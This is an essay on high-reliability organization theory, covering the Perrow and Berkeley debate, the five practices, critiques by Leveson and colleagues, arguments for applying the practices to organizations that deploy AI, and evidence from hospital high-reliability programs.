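# High-Reliability Practices in Organizations That Deploy AI

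## Where high-reliability practices come from and why they were proposed for AI

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs hazardous, complex operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control centers and nuclear power plants are the usual examples. Researchers began studying them in the mid-1980s and credited their safety records largely to habits that keep staff expecting failure, such as reporting small mistakes and letting a junior person stop the work. Hospitals later tried to copy these habits. Since 2018, some computer scientists and safety researchers have argued that organizations using artificial intelligence for high-stakes work need the same habits, because powerful AI magnifies its operators' mistakes.

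### Perrow's thesis and the Berkeley studies

High-reliability research began as an answer to the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry on the theory, traces the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one failure alone, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to and made the accident worse. More than half the core melted, and Perrow thought all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

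Perrow explained such accidents by two properties of a system, complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that no designer foresaw and no operator can directly see. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads quickly and directly to others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails everyone understands why. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such a system a serious accident will happen sooner or later, even if everyone tries hard to prevent it. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may be very rare. He concluded that society should redesign the most dangerous of these systems, shrink them or give them up.

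Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers. Tight coupling calls for central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the top of the organization sees the whole system. Complexity calls for decentralized control, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that one organization could have both kinds of control.

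Perrow's thesis applies to fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) denied that Chernobyl and Fukushima were normal accidents, since at Fukushima, for instance, managers had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Perrow also gave alertness some credit in the encyclopedia entry. Many computers failed at the turn of the year 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, which Perrow thought more likely when everyone is watching for trouble. So a reader can accept Perrow's theory and still believe that better habits would prevent most disasters.

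Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organizations that should have failed but had not. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) accepted that Perrow's view seemed well grounded but described three apparent exceptions: Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control, and the management of Pacific Gas and Electric's power grid. Roberts's later history of the project, *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, instead lists the third case as the same company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The team spent long periods aboard ship watching the work. Roberts recalls that questionnaires were of little use because the researchers did not yet know enough to write good questions.

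The carriers were the most surprising case. Almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so, and many sailors were about twenty years old. Yet they landed jets on a moving deck by catching each one with cables attached to four braking engines. A separate team set each engine by hand for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. Crew members repeated the settings over the radio while as many as a dozen people around the ship listened. Experienced listeners waited for anything that departed from the routine rather than following every word. The USS *Enterprise* reached its 250,000th arrested landing while the researchers were aboard in April 1987, which meant about a million settings. The ship had no recorded case of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting.

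That number should be read with care because crews did not have to report a wrong setting that someone caught in time, so nobody knows how many there were. The ship's record shows that the cross-checking worked, but not how often it caught an error. Experienced chiefs remembered perhaps six or seven serious setting errors across the whole fleet in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues used this to estimate a rate of about one in a million. Roberts also concedes that most research in the field starts by picking organizations already thought to be reliable, and critics dispute the theory for this and other reasons.

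### The five practices

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the case studies into five practices. Earlier work had mostly listed the conditions found in reliable organizations. According to *Organizing for High Reliability*, The Field Guide's summary of their paper, they contributed an account of what people in those organizations do from moment to moment to stop small errors from adding up.

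Preoccupation with failure means treating small errors and near misses as signs of wider trouble, and not taking a quiet period as proof of safety. A near miss is an error or hazard that could have caused harm but did not. In one of the paper's examples, a sailor received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded every aircraft. The reward makes sense because it encourages other sailors to report the tools they lose.

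Several of the other practices are easiest to see in cases where they were missing. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) takes as its main case the Cerro Grande fire of May 2000. A crew in New Mexico lit a planned burn of 300 acres to clear dead wood, and the fire escaped. It burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes and did about $1 billion of damage.

Reluctance to simplify means keeping several explanations of an event open instead of settling on the first convenient one. All planning requires some simplification, and before the Cerro Grande burn the crew's leader, the "burn boss", reduced slope, fuel and other conditions to a single complexity score. The burn boss used the scale correctly, but someone had posted the wrong scale online by mistake, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. The burn scored low to moderate, but would have scored moderate to high on the right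 scale. A high-complexity burn would have required more firefighters on standby, and the burn boss was not qualified to lead one.

Sensitivity to operations means keeping track of how the work and the system are currently behaving. At midnight the burn boss sent most of the exhausted crew down the mountain, leaving six people with a fire that was more active than planned. At 3 a.m. the burn boss asked the regional dispatch center for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher could not approve the request without a supervisor, who came in at seven, and Weick doubts that the dispatcher knew the crew had left. Later that morning the center refused to release anyone until the burn boss declared that the fire had escaped, and the burn boss replied that the crew was trying to prevent that.

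These first three practices are about noticing trouble early, while commitment to resilience means preparing to contain and recover from failures that were not prevented. In Weick's account, an HRO still makes errors, but they do not disable it. On the carriers, units normally ran below full capacity so that they could absorb the work of a unit that failed, and most officers knew several jobs besides their own.

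Deference to expertise means letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. The 1999 paper called this "under-specification of structures", because the organization deliberately leaves open who will handle what. Weick and Sutcliffe later gave it the better-known name. On a carrier's flight deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger. Officers may criticize the decision later, but they do not punish a wrong one. This arrangement was the Berkeley group's reply to Perrow's dilemma. The Navy keeps a steep formal hierarchy but runs the flight deck as if it were nearly flat, so the same people provide central control and local judgment.

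### How AI errors differ from a worn part

The misposted scale at Cerro Grande is a better model of an AI error than a burst pipe. A worn part usually fails in one place. Engineers can estimate how often it will fail, the machine often stops or leaks when it does, and a new part fixes the problem. The scale, by contrast, kept working and gave a reasonable-looking number that would have misled any burn boss who downloaded it.

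A wrong answer from an AI system comes in the same form as a right one. *Radiation oncology at crossroads* (Bakhtiari, 2025), a letter proposing high-reliability principles for AI in cancer radiotherapy, gives a hypothetical example. Software outlines the organs on a patient's scan so that staff can aim the radiation around them, but it leaves a gap between the brainstem and the spinal cord, where there should be none. No alarm sounds, so the patient's safety depends on someone noticing the error. The team sees the gap during setup, pauses the treatment, and works out how the missing piece affects the dose.

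The same error can also recur wherever the same model is used. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chose which patients should receive extra care, using their past health costs as a stand-in for how sick they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried explicitly about bias but still missed this. No part of the system had broken, and a second copy would have made the same mistake.

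Repeated errors weaken the independent check, the oldest safeguard in the HRO studies. The four braking engines on the *Enterprise* had four separate crews, so two crews were unlikely to make the same mistake. Two clinics that compare notes written by the same model do not have that protection. A widely used model creates what Perrow calls "common-mode" connections, where several functions depend on one component and fail along with it. He lists these connections among the features that make a system complex.

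A vendor can replace the model behind a product for every customer at once. Kroll and colleagues describe a faulty update to a security program, not itself an AI system, that halted a large share of the world's computers and disrupted transport and financial markets. That failure was obvious, but an update that makes a model slightly worse at one kind of case is harder to notice because the computers keep running. Accuracy can also decline without an update when patients, data or work habits change, a problem known as drift.

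All this strengthens the case for habits that keep people looking for errors. It also makes those habits harder to practice, because they begin with someone noticing a small failure, and an AI system may produce few that anyone recognizes.

### Dietterich's argument

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made an early case for applying high-reliability practices to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), a short note with no experiments. He argued that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must form a high-reliability organization (HRO). Making the software more accurate is not enough, because a human organization always decides where to use it and what to do with its output. The US Navy had set a precedent, according to the defense writer Paul Scharre, by adopting HRO practices on its cruisers equipped with Aegis, a highly automated ship-defense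 system, after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner.

The first of Dietterich's three lessons was that engineers should build the five practices into AI systems themselves. A system would monitor its own behavior, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It would combine several different models, so that an error in one would not necessarily determine the outcome. It would behave predictably enough for it and the team to work from the same information about the situation, and it would help the team improvise plans. It would also estimate what it and each team member do well, so that hard cases go to the person best able to handle them.

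Another lesson was a limit on deployment: nobody should use AI where the surrounding organization cannot reach high reliability. Dietterich's example was face recognition by the South Wales police, who had published results from 15 deployments at public events. The system correctly picked out 234 people wanted on arrest warrants. It also raised 2,451 false alarms. The share of alarms that were false is therefore

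$$\frac{2451}{2451+234} = \frac{2451}{2685} \approx 91.3\%.$$

What Dietterich calls the false alarm rate is the share of alarms that were wrong. The share of passers-by wrongly flagged must have been far smaller. The average event produced about 16 correct matches and 163 false ones. If the cameras had scanned 50,000 faces at each event (a made-up figure), the system would have wrongly flagged about one face in 300. Nine alarms in ten would still have been wrong, because so few people in a crowd are wanted. Police who want to miss nobody also have to set the matching threshold low, which flags more lookalikes.

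A staffed control room could handle about 180 alarms per event, which is few enough for people to check each one against the photograph before anyone approaches a member of the public. A false alarm would then take a minute of someone's attention. Staff could also look for patterns in the false alarms, keep the list of warrants current and check where the photographs came from. Dietterich did not know what procedures the South Wales police actually followed, so these are steps such an organization could take. Checking also works only if staff stay attentive, which is harder when the system has usually been right (automation complacency).

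The same software would be more dangerous in an officer's body camera, as some had proposed for police in the United States. The officer would be alone, facing someone who may be armed, when the camera signaled a match. If the error rate were anything like the one in South Wales, the match would probably be wrong, but the officer would have no colleague to compare the photographs and no time to do it safely. In Perrow's terms, the body camera couples the alarm to the use of force more tightly than the control room does. Dietterich could not think of an organizational design that would let an officer in a firefight handle the technology properly. The example is convincing because it keeps the model and its error rate the same, so the added danger comes from the organization.

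Dietterich's remaining proposal is that AI systems should monitor the human team for complacency, overconfidence and similar failings, and should be able to halt operations when they find them. This is harder to accept, because the note has no evidence that software could judge these failings well, and a system that can stop the work is one more component that can fail. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island, for example, was in a new safety device.

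### The 2026 restatement, and two places to look for evidence

Kroll and colleagues returned to the argument in 2026 with more emphasis on the organization and less on the machine. They argue that a good AUC (area under the curve), a common score for how well a model separates one class of cases from another, shows only that a component works. They also argue that components which all work as specified can still combine to cause an accident. They cite research on high-reliability organizations as evidence that organizations can sometimes stay safe with unreliable parts if people actively manage the weaknesses. They say organizations responsible for AI should expect failures and near misses and rehearse how to recognize them and respond.

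They are warier than Dietterich about how an organization becomes highly reliable. They argue that managers cannot simply install a culture, since a company can appoint an official critic and then ignore the criticism. Permission to raise a concern changes little unless the organization has agreed beforehand that the concern will be decisive, "rather than relitigating the issue each time". Perrow had long worried that every added control brings more complexity. On this point they side with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that a control can help if its designers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. They also call the validation of new governance practices for AI an open research problem. Like Dietterich, they base their argument on other industries and do not test it.

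Hospitals and software operations offer something closer to a test. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a note on Perrow's book from a US government patient-safety site, describes hospitals as both complex and tightly coupled, so they fit his description. Many had adopted high-reliability programs before AI arrived, and they now use AI in work such as outlining organs for radiotherapy. In software operations, the main discipline for keeping large online services running is site reliability engineering. Staff rehearse disasters and write a review, called a postmortem, after an incident. They also use an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure that a service may have before new launches must wait. Kroll and colleagues regard this as proof that fast-changing software can be run with HRO-like discipline, provided that leaders commit to the limit in advance. But they also point out that site reliability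 engineers accept what they consider the right amount of failure, mostly downtime or slow service, while safety engineers aim to avoid defined harms altogether.

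## Objections to the theory and how they apply to AI

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), the most detailed critique of high-reliability research, also distinguishes reliability from safety and argues that the researchers confused the two. It adds that they studied only organizations with good records and offered everyone else lessons from places that worked under unusually favorable conditions.

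### What a good safety record can show

Leveson and colleagues criticize the Berkeley group for selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. Suppose every aircraft carrier with a good record has its crew repeat settings over the radio. This is weak evidence that repeating them prevents accidents, because carriers with bad records may do the same. A researcher would have to compare the two groups, or follow one ship before and after it took up the habit, and the Berkeley group did neither.

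The organizations' good records also have other possible explanations. The Sustainable Minerals Institute's *What do we really know about HROs?* (2021) is a review for the mining industry, written after a government-commissioned report urged mines in Queensland, Australia, to adopt the theory. It notes that all three of the original organizations were closely regulated and had little direct exposure to market pressure. The researchers studied them at a single point in time and did not trace how they had become reliable. Andrew Hopkins, who has written books on BP's accidents at Texas City and in the Gulf of Mexico, thinks that "aggressive, knowledgeable watchers" help produce such organizations. If so, regulators deserve some of the credit that the theory gives to staff habits.

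Even the people doing the work may not know which of their habits matter. Roberts tells a story, which may not be true, about an officer who watched an American gun crew train on the eve of the Second World War. One soldier stood with an arm stretched out and a fist clenched, and nobody could explain why. A veteran of the previous war recognized the posture as the one used to hold the horses, which were no longer there. Roberts thinks high-reliability organizations probably keep similar outdated habits. The Berkeley team knew little about the organizations' histories, so it would have had difficulty spotting them.

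Defenders of the theory answer that the group never set out to prove what causes safety. Bourrier (2011) writes in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that the researchers deliberately picked a few organizations that society does not allow to fail, and had no plan to test a large sample. They also did not want to give recommendations, and Rochlin wrote that they were not there to make things work better. This is a fair defense of the fieldwork but not of the programs that came later, because a study that describes how an aircraft carrier works cannot show that the same habits would make a hospital safer, with or without AI.

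Later research has done little to close that gap. Roberts called the first advice to managers tentative, and Roberts and Denise Rousseau explicitly excluded hospital emergency rooms from the category. The Sustainable Minerals Institute points out that nobody had tested the five practices in any measured way when Weick and Sutcliffe published them as guidance. A search of nearly 1,500 papers found much about the theory, little about putting it into practice, and even less about whether it succeeded over time. Researchers who looked for published methods of building or measuring high reliability found only six papers on how an organization becomes highly reliable. They found no organization seeking high reliability that had used the questionnaires Weick and Sutcliffe designed to check its progress.

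Leveson goes further in *Safety-III*, a later paper on health care, reporting that organizations that followed the principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past thirty years. Leveson cites the official reports on the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. These cases could be part of the missing comparison, but a company can adopt the vocabulary of high reliability without the practice, so the claim depends on what staff at those sites did before the accidents. Leveson also picked the two cases by their outcome, which is the flaw Leveson finds in the Berkeley studies. Leveson's remark that industries with low accident rates use system safety engineering, Leveson's own field, has the same flaw.

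The selection problem affects nearly every theory of safety, because serious accidents are too rare to study by experiment. It is a reason to be less confident about the five practices in every field, not just in AI.

Near misses also leave the argument unsettled. Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) collected near misses in the handling of nuclear weapons. Bourrier credits Sagan with starting the debate by setting the Berkeley group's "optimistic" theory against Perrow's "pessimistic" one. Leveson and colleagues point out that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and that a reader can take Sagan's incidents as evidence of either luck or robust defenses.

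If a hospital logs forty caught AI errors a month, its reviewers could be good or its model could be bad. To tell which, the hospital needs to know how many errors the reviewers missed, which a log of catches does not show.

Perrow's own position is hard to test, for a related reason. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to one of his commentaries, reports his view that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not staff follow high-reliability practices. Both an accident and a long period without one are consistent with this view.

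### Deciding which organizations qualify

It is also unclear which organizations the theory covers. *Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers* summarizes his 2007 paper on the problem as a detailed critique of the original research and of later attempts to identify HROs by measurement. Hopkins has called HROs "very elusive creatures" that exist more in theory than in the real world.

Roberts proposed an early test that classed an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost every organization would pass. Most hazardous operations could in principle fail at any second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so an operation with one fatal disaster every day would still pass because it avoided 86,399 others.

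They recommend comparing accident rates for a particular activity over the same operating time. By that standard, they say, landing on a carrier is fairly dangerous compared with many other high-risk activities. The *Enterprise*'s spotless record covered only one kind of mistake, a wrong setting on the braking engines.

Counting avoided failures is even less useful for AI because of the volume of work. Suppose a model drafts a million records a week and makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 (both figures are made up). Its owner could truthfully report that it had avoided 999,900 dangerous errors that week, even though it had also made 100.

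Rochlin gave the theory's defenders a better definition in 1993, based on the demands high-reliability organizations face rather than on their records. Roberts thinks it gives fairly clear boundaries. Society lets these organizations operate only if they are reliable, but also insists on full service. Managers cannot easily trade safety for capacity. Staff avoid learning by trial and error because they may not get another trial after the first error, and outsiders notice and criticize any decline almost immediately.

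Rochlin also thought "reliability-seeking" might have been a better name, because "high reliability" suggests a fixed standard that an organization has met. Weick similarly worried that managers who win the title will think they can move on to other things. On this view, reliability is something people keep doing, which answers much of the complaint about labels. A team using AI can therefore adopt the practices without first proving that it qualifies as a high-reliability organization.

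Rochlin's definition shows how far most users of AI are from the original cases. A software firm that releases a feature and repairs it when customers complain is learning by trial and error, and the harm is usually bearable. A hospital is under more pressure not to fail, but its staff may take months to notice that a model has become slightly worse at one kind of case. A failure on an aircraft carrier gets everyone's attention, whereas someone often has to find an AI failure and then persuade others that it matters.

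### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson and colleagues argue that high-reliability researchers wrongly treat reliability and safety as the same thing, and that Perrow made a similar mistake by assuming that every accident begins with something failing. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it meets its production targets while poisoning the neighbors, and a plant that is never built is safe even though it produces nothing.

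The main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As it descended toward Mars, its landing legs unfolded and generated spurious signals. This noise was expected, and the legs had not malfunctioned. The software engineers had understood such signals to mean that the craft had landed, so the software shut the engines down too early and the craft crashed. The legs, the engines and the software all met their specifications, but the designers had not accounted for how the legs and the software would interact.

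*Safety-III* describes a hospital case in which a nurse did not give a patient a certain drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and leaving it out had done no harm. But this kind of operation was new to the hospital and required the drug. Nobody had told the nurse, the usual conversation between doctor and nurse did not cover it, and the electronic record did not show who was responsible. Everyone thought somebody else was giving it. Nobody investigated the whole arrangement until the same thing had happened three times. The case did not center on a machine, but an AI system that drafted the handoff from past cases would probably have left the drug out too, because those cases did not include it.

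The distinction matters to anyone buying a model because a vendor's accuracy score measures reliability. It shows how often the output matched the right answers in a test, but not what staff will do with the output or what else depends on it. The model Kroll and colleagues describe, which chose patients for extra care by their past health costs, could have predicted costs perfectly and still underestimated how sick Black patients were.

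This objection is weaker against the five practices, because two of them, reluctance to simplify and sensitivity to operations, are largely about how people and components work together. The misposted scale at Cerro Grande was a failure in how they worked together. The objection would be serious against a program that only told each person and each component to be more reliable.

Dulac and colleagues write that other organizations should copy many parts of the carriers' safety culture. But they object to calling it a culture of reliability, because the name can mislead people about what would make a complex system safer. That warning applies to any safety program, but it is especially useful with AI, where accuracy is the easiest thing to measure.

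### The conditions behind the original records

Finally, Leveson and colleagues object that the Berkeley organizations had advantages that most others lack, such as thorough technical knowledge. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing." Leveson and colleagues reply that with such complete knowledge, ordinary safety engineering can lower the risk fairly easily.

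Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the Space Shuttle. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external fuel tank during liftoff but still did not fully understand why. The Shuttle had more than 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and at any time it flew with over 3,000 waivers, each allowing flight despite a problem engineers had not completely resolved.

The technology was also stable. Air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for thirty years, and carriers had seen only a few major changes in about seventy-five. Carrier crews came and went, but each new crew had to learn much the same equipment. This stability had a drawback in air traffic control, where repeated failures to bring in new technology left the skies close to gridlock.

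Safety was a main goal of the organizations studied, or at least conflicted little with their other goals. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when officers could postpone flights in bad weather without major consequences. Most organizations have a main purpose other than safety and are under pressure to achieve it quickly. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station.

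The clearest success Leveson and colleagues could find was SUBSAFE, a US Navy program that protects submarines from flooding. In 45 years, the Navy had lost no submarine in the program to hull failure. But SUBSAFE has a narrow task that conflicts with hardly any of the Navy's other goals for a submarine.

Finally, the critics deny that these systems were tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handoffs between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. An aircraft carrier can delay a landing or divert the plane. If the critics are right, the Berkeley cases were not exceptions to Perrow's theory.

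Leveson and colleagues think Perrow misjudged some of the systems he rated. He rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled, though their accident records are good. He rated mining fairly low, though it has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some of the ratings from how often accidents happened, which would make them circular. Leveson and colleagues also stress that engineers can usually choose how much coupling to build into a system, so it is not a fixed property of an industry.

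The best reply to these objections is that the practices are meant for surprises, not for the part of the work that everyone understands. La Porte and Consolini write that people in high-reliability organizations (HROs) know almost everything about their work but fear being lulled into thinking they have prepared for every contingency. Rochlin's definition likewise includes events that an organization can foresee only in general terms. The field has also become more realistic about conflicting goals. In a chapter that Roberts summarizes, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai describe HROs as continually bargaining over which goal comes first and rewarding both efficiency and safety.

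This reply is right about the purpose of the practices, but people can notice a surprise only if they know what normal looks like. The radio listeners on the *Enterprise* knew this because the routine rarely varied. Someone new to the ship would not have noticed a wrong setting when they heard one. When a technology changes every few months and nobody can predict how it will fail, it is harder even for alert people to tell that something is wrong.

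### A hospital and a software firm

Two hypothetical organizations illustrate how many of these conditions a user of AI can expect. One is a hospital that buys a model to outline organs for radiotherapy. The other is a software firm whose engineers use coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change code with little step-by-step supervision.

| Condition | Carriers and air traffic control | Hospital with a bought-in model | Software firm with coding agents |
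|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly full technical knowledge | Yes | Staff know anatomy, but not how the model will err | Engineers can read the code, but cannot predict the agent's mistakes |
| Stable technology | Yes, for decades | Only if the hospital controls updates | Rarely |
| Safety as a main goal | Yes, in peacetime | Yes, but one risk to patients trades against another | Usually a limit on the work, not its purpose |
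| Loose coupling | Yes, by design | Yes, if staff review the output before treatment | Yes, if releases are gradual and easy to reverse |

Neither organization knows its AI as well as a carrier crew knows its braking engines. The hospital's staff can usually tell a good outline from a bad one if they look closely. But they probably cannot examine the model's training data, and even the vendor cannot list every unusual anatomy on which the model will fail.

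Engineers at a software firm can read every line an agent writes and rerun the tests as often as they like. But they used to learn how a program worked by writing it. As agents write more of the code, engineers have to set aside time to learn how it works.

The hospital has a better chance than the software firm of keeping its technology stable. It can ask the vendor for notice of each update, run the new version on a fixed set of old scans, and keep the old version until the results are satisfactory. Its staff could then use one version long enough to learn its usual mistakes. The software firm could also keep an old agent, but it would give up improvements that its competitors are using. Leveson and colleagues consider technical stability impractical for most companies that compete on innovation. Each time the firm adopts a new agent, some of what its engineers know about the old one's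 mistakes no longer applies.

Goals conflict in both settings, but in different ways. Leveson and colleagues count health care among the fields where safety is part of the mission, but they say putting safety first makes no sense there because both treating a patient and not treating one are risky. Spending twenty more minutes checking one patient's outline may delay another patient's treatment.

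Buying the model from a vendor adds another conflict. Dulac and colleagues quote an observation that employees of NASA's contractors found it harder to report bad news when their company could lose an important customer. A model vendor's employees have the same reason to keep quiet. In the software firm, safety competes directly with the release schedule. Agreeing on an error budget settles part of that conflict in advance, but this works better for downtime than for a security hole nobody has noticed. The firm would face most of these problems even if people wrote all its code.

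Coupling is the condition both organizations have the most control over. Reviewing each outline days before treatment, instead of sending it straight to the treatment machine, gives the hospital time to redraw it. The review does not remove every connection, since a bad update to the model can still affect every patient whose scan it processes that week.

The software firm can release a change to a small share of users first, keep the previous version ready, and deny its agents access to the live customer database. If it lets an agent alter that database directly, it loses much of the protection these measures provide. Dietterich's body-camera example depends on the same choice.

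Missing knowledge and constant change are therefore the strongest objections to bringing the practices to AI. Better habits cannot fully make up for either, and neither organization can easily get rid of them. Both organizations can still arrange the work so that a mistake stays small and someone has time to catch it. For example, the software firm could have an agent make a database change on a copy first, then have an engineer review the result before the change reaches any customer.

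## What happened when hospitals adopted high-reliability programs

Most hospitals lacked the habits that aircraft carrier crews in the Berkeley studies already had when the researchers arrived, and over the past two decades many have tried to acquire them. Their results are the best available test of whether an organization can learn the five practices. None of the hospital studies concerns AI. Most look at ordinary hospital harm, such as infections, falls and medication errors, or at how staff think about safety.

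Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, reviewed 11 studies published from 2016 to 2025, selected from 3,305 search records. They conclude that high-reliability programs improve patient safety but, as is usual for this kind of review, they did not grade the quality of the studies. Most of the studies had designs that could not show that a program made patients safer. Five compared hospitals or staff at a single point in time, and three relied largely on interviews or focus groups, including one with 18 nursing teachers. Only three followed hospitals as they adopted a program.

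### What the hospitals were aiming for

Many US hospitals took their plan from the Joint Commission, which accredits or certifies more than 20,000 health care organizations. In *High-Reliability Health Care*, written for the commission, Chassin and Loeb (2013) said they knew of no hospital that was highly reliable in all its work, and no well-documented blueprint for making an unreliable organization reliable. Hospital staff typically cleaned their hands only about 40% of the times they should have. Between 85% and 99% of alarms from bedside devices signaled no danger, and some staff responded by turning the sound down or off.

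Chassin and Loeb therefore advised against adopting the five practices all at once. If every worker began to report every unsafe condition, the reports would overwhelm the people who had to fix the problems. They proposed a gradual path with 14 components, grouped under leadership, safety culture and process improvement. A hospital rates itself on each component as "beginning", "developing", "advancing" or "approaching" high reliability. They didn't include a stage for hospitals that had achieved high reliability because they had no such hospital to describe.

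The process-improvement part came from manufacturing. Chassin and Loeb thought that methods for maintaining a nearly perfect procedure were of little use for one that failed half the time. They recommended tools such as lean and six sigma, which are used to find the specific causes of a failure and remove the most common ones. In eight hospitals that used these tools, the rate of hand cleaning rose from 47.5% to 81%. That is a large gain, but a factory could make a similar one without knowing anything about high-reliability organizations. Hospital programs often mix the five practices with ordinary improvements like this, which makes their results hard to interpret.

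### The children's hospitals

The most encouraging result comes from Solutions for Patient Safety, a network of US children's hospitals. Lyren and colleagues (2017) followed 32 of its hospitals for three years. The hospitals adopted "bundles", short sets of steps that staff carry out every time to prevent a particular harm, such as an infection from a catheter. Twenty-one of the hospitals also worked on their safety culture to reduce serious safety events, which are departures from accepted practice that badly hurt or kill a patient. According to Morales and colleagues, the rate of these events fell from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days, a drop of 32%. Eight of nine common hospital-acquired conditions also became less frequent, by 9% to 71%.

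The study had no comparison hospitals. AHRQ PSNet's *Children's hospitals' solutions for patient safety collaborative impact on hospital-acquired harm* (2018), a US government summary, says this leaves the cause of the improvement unclear. It also notes that the hospitals had volunteered and paid an annual fee to take part. Their leaders were probably already determined to improve safety, and the hospitals might have improved without the network.

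Background trends explain part of the improvement. Researchers later followed 99 hospitals in the network and adjusted for changes already under way before each hospital joined. After that adjustment, joining was associated with improvement in three of eight conditions: bloodstream infections from central catheters, the more harmful falls, and adverse drug events. These three results are still good evidence that the network helped. But the later analysis did not cover serious safety events, the outcome the culture work was meant to change.

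It is also unclear whether a bundle is a high-reliability practice. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, count bundles as an application of reluctance to simplify and sensitivity to operations. Chassin and Loeb cite a similar tool, a three-step protocol to prevent surgery on the wrong part of the body, as an example of oversimplifying, because it did not address errors made earlier, when the operation is scheduled. If a checklist can count either as one of the practices or as a failure to follow it, its success is weak evidence for the theory behind the practices.

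Randall and colleagues asked all 95 hospitals then in the network to rate themselves on the Joint Commission's scale, and included 25 in the analysis. They compared each hospital's rating with its total count of eight kinds of harm over a year, adjusting for size and staffing. The overall rating had no significant relationship with harm (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05), and neither did the ratings for leadership or process improvement. But each extra point for safety culture was significantly associated with 37% lower odds of being in a worse quartile for harm (odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.95).

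The safety-culture result is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested four scores. If the tests were independent and no score mattered, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would still be about 19%. In the same statistical model, more nursing hours per patient were also associated with more harm, probably because hospitals with sicker patients need more nurses and see more harm. A similar difference between hospitals could explain the culture result.

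The study could also have missed a real benefit, because it covered only twenty-five hospitals and their ratings were close together. The hospitals also looked for harm in different ways. Some actively searched for it, which finds more cases, while others waited for staff to report it. If the hospitals with the best habits searched hardest, they would have looked worse than they were.

### The veterans' hospitals

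The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, piloted its high-reliability program at the Truman VA Medical Center from 2016 to 2018 before extending it to its other hospitals. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues, 2022) lists ten components of the program, including daily walk-arounds by leaders, a monthly safety forum, team training and yearly simulations. Because one hospital started all ten together, nobody can tell which of them mattered.

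Reports of events that did little or no lasting harm rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, while reports of near misses that could have caused severe harm fell from 104 to 42. The rate of serious events did not change, although the discussion in Morales and colleagues' review mistakenly lists Truman among the places where it fell. The rise in minor reports could reflect greater openness, and the fall in near misses could reflect greater safety. But staff may also have reported fewer of the near misses that occurred, or classed more of them as minor.

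Scores on the hospital's safety-culture survey improved too, but 232 frontline staff answered it in 2016 and 1,138 in 2019, so the two surveys may have reached quite different people. Truman's death and complication rates are better evidence, because they depend less on what staff choose to report. Both improved immediately against the VHA average, which is surprisingly fast for a program that held much of its training once a year. Sculli and colleagues say that the effect on these rates and on serious events needs further study.

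*Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared the 18 VHA hospitals that started a high-reliability program in 2019 with the VHA's 121 others. Survey scores for openness about errors rose by 4.95 points at the early hospitals and 3.25 at the others. Scores for "just culture", meaning fair treatment of staff who make mistakes, rose by 0.32 at the early hospitals and fell by 0.60 at the others. The difference in teamwork scores was smaller, and trust scores did not differ significantly. The early hospitals also reported more safety events.

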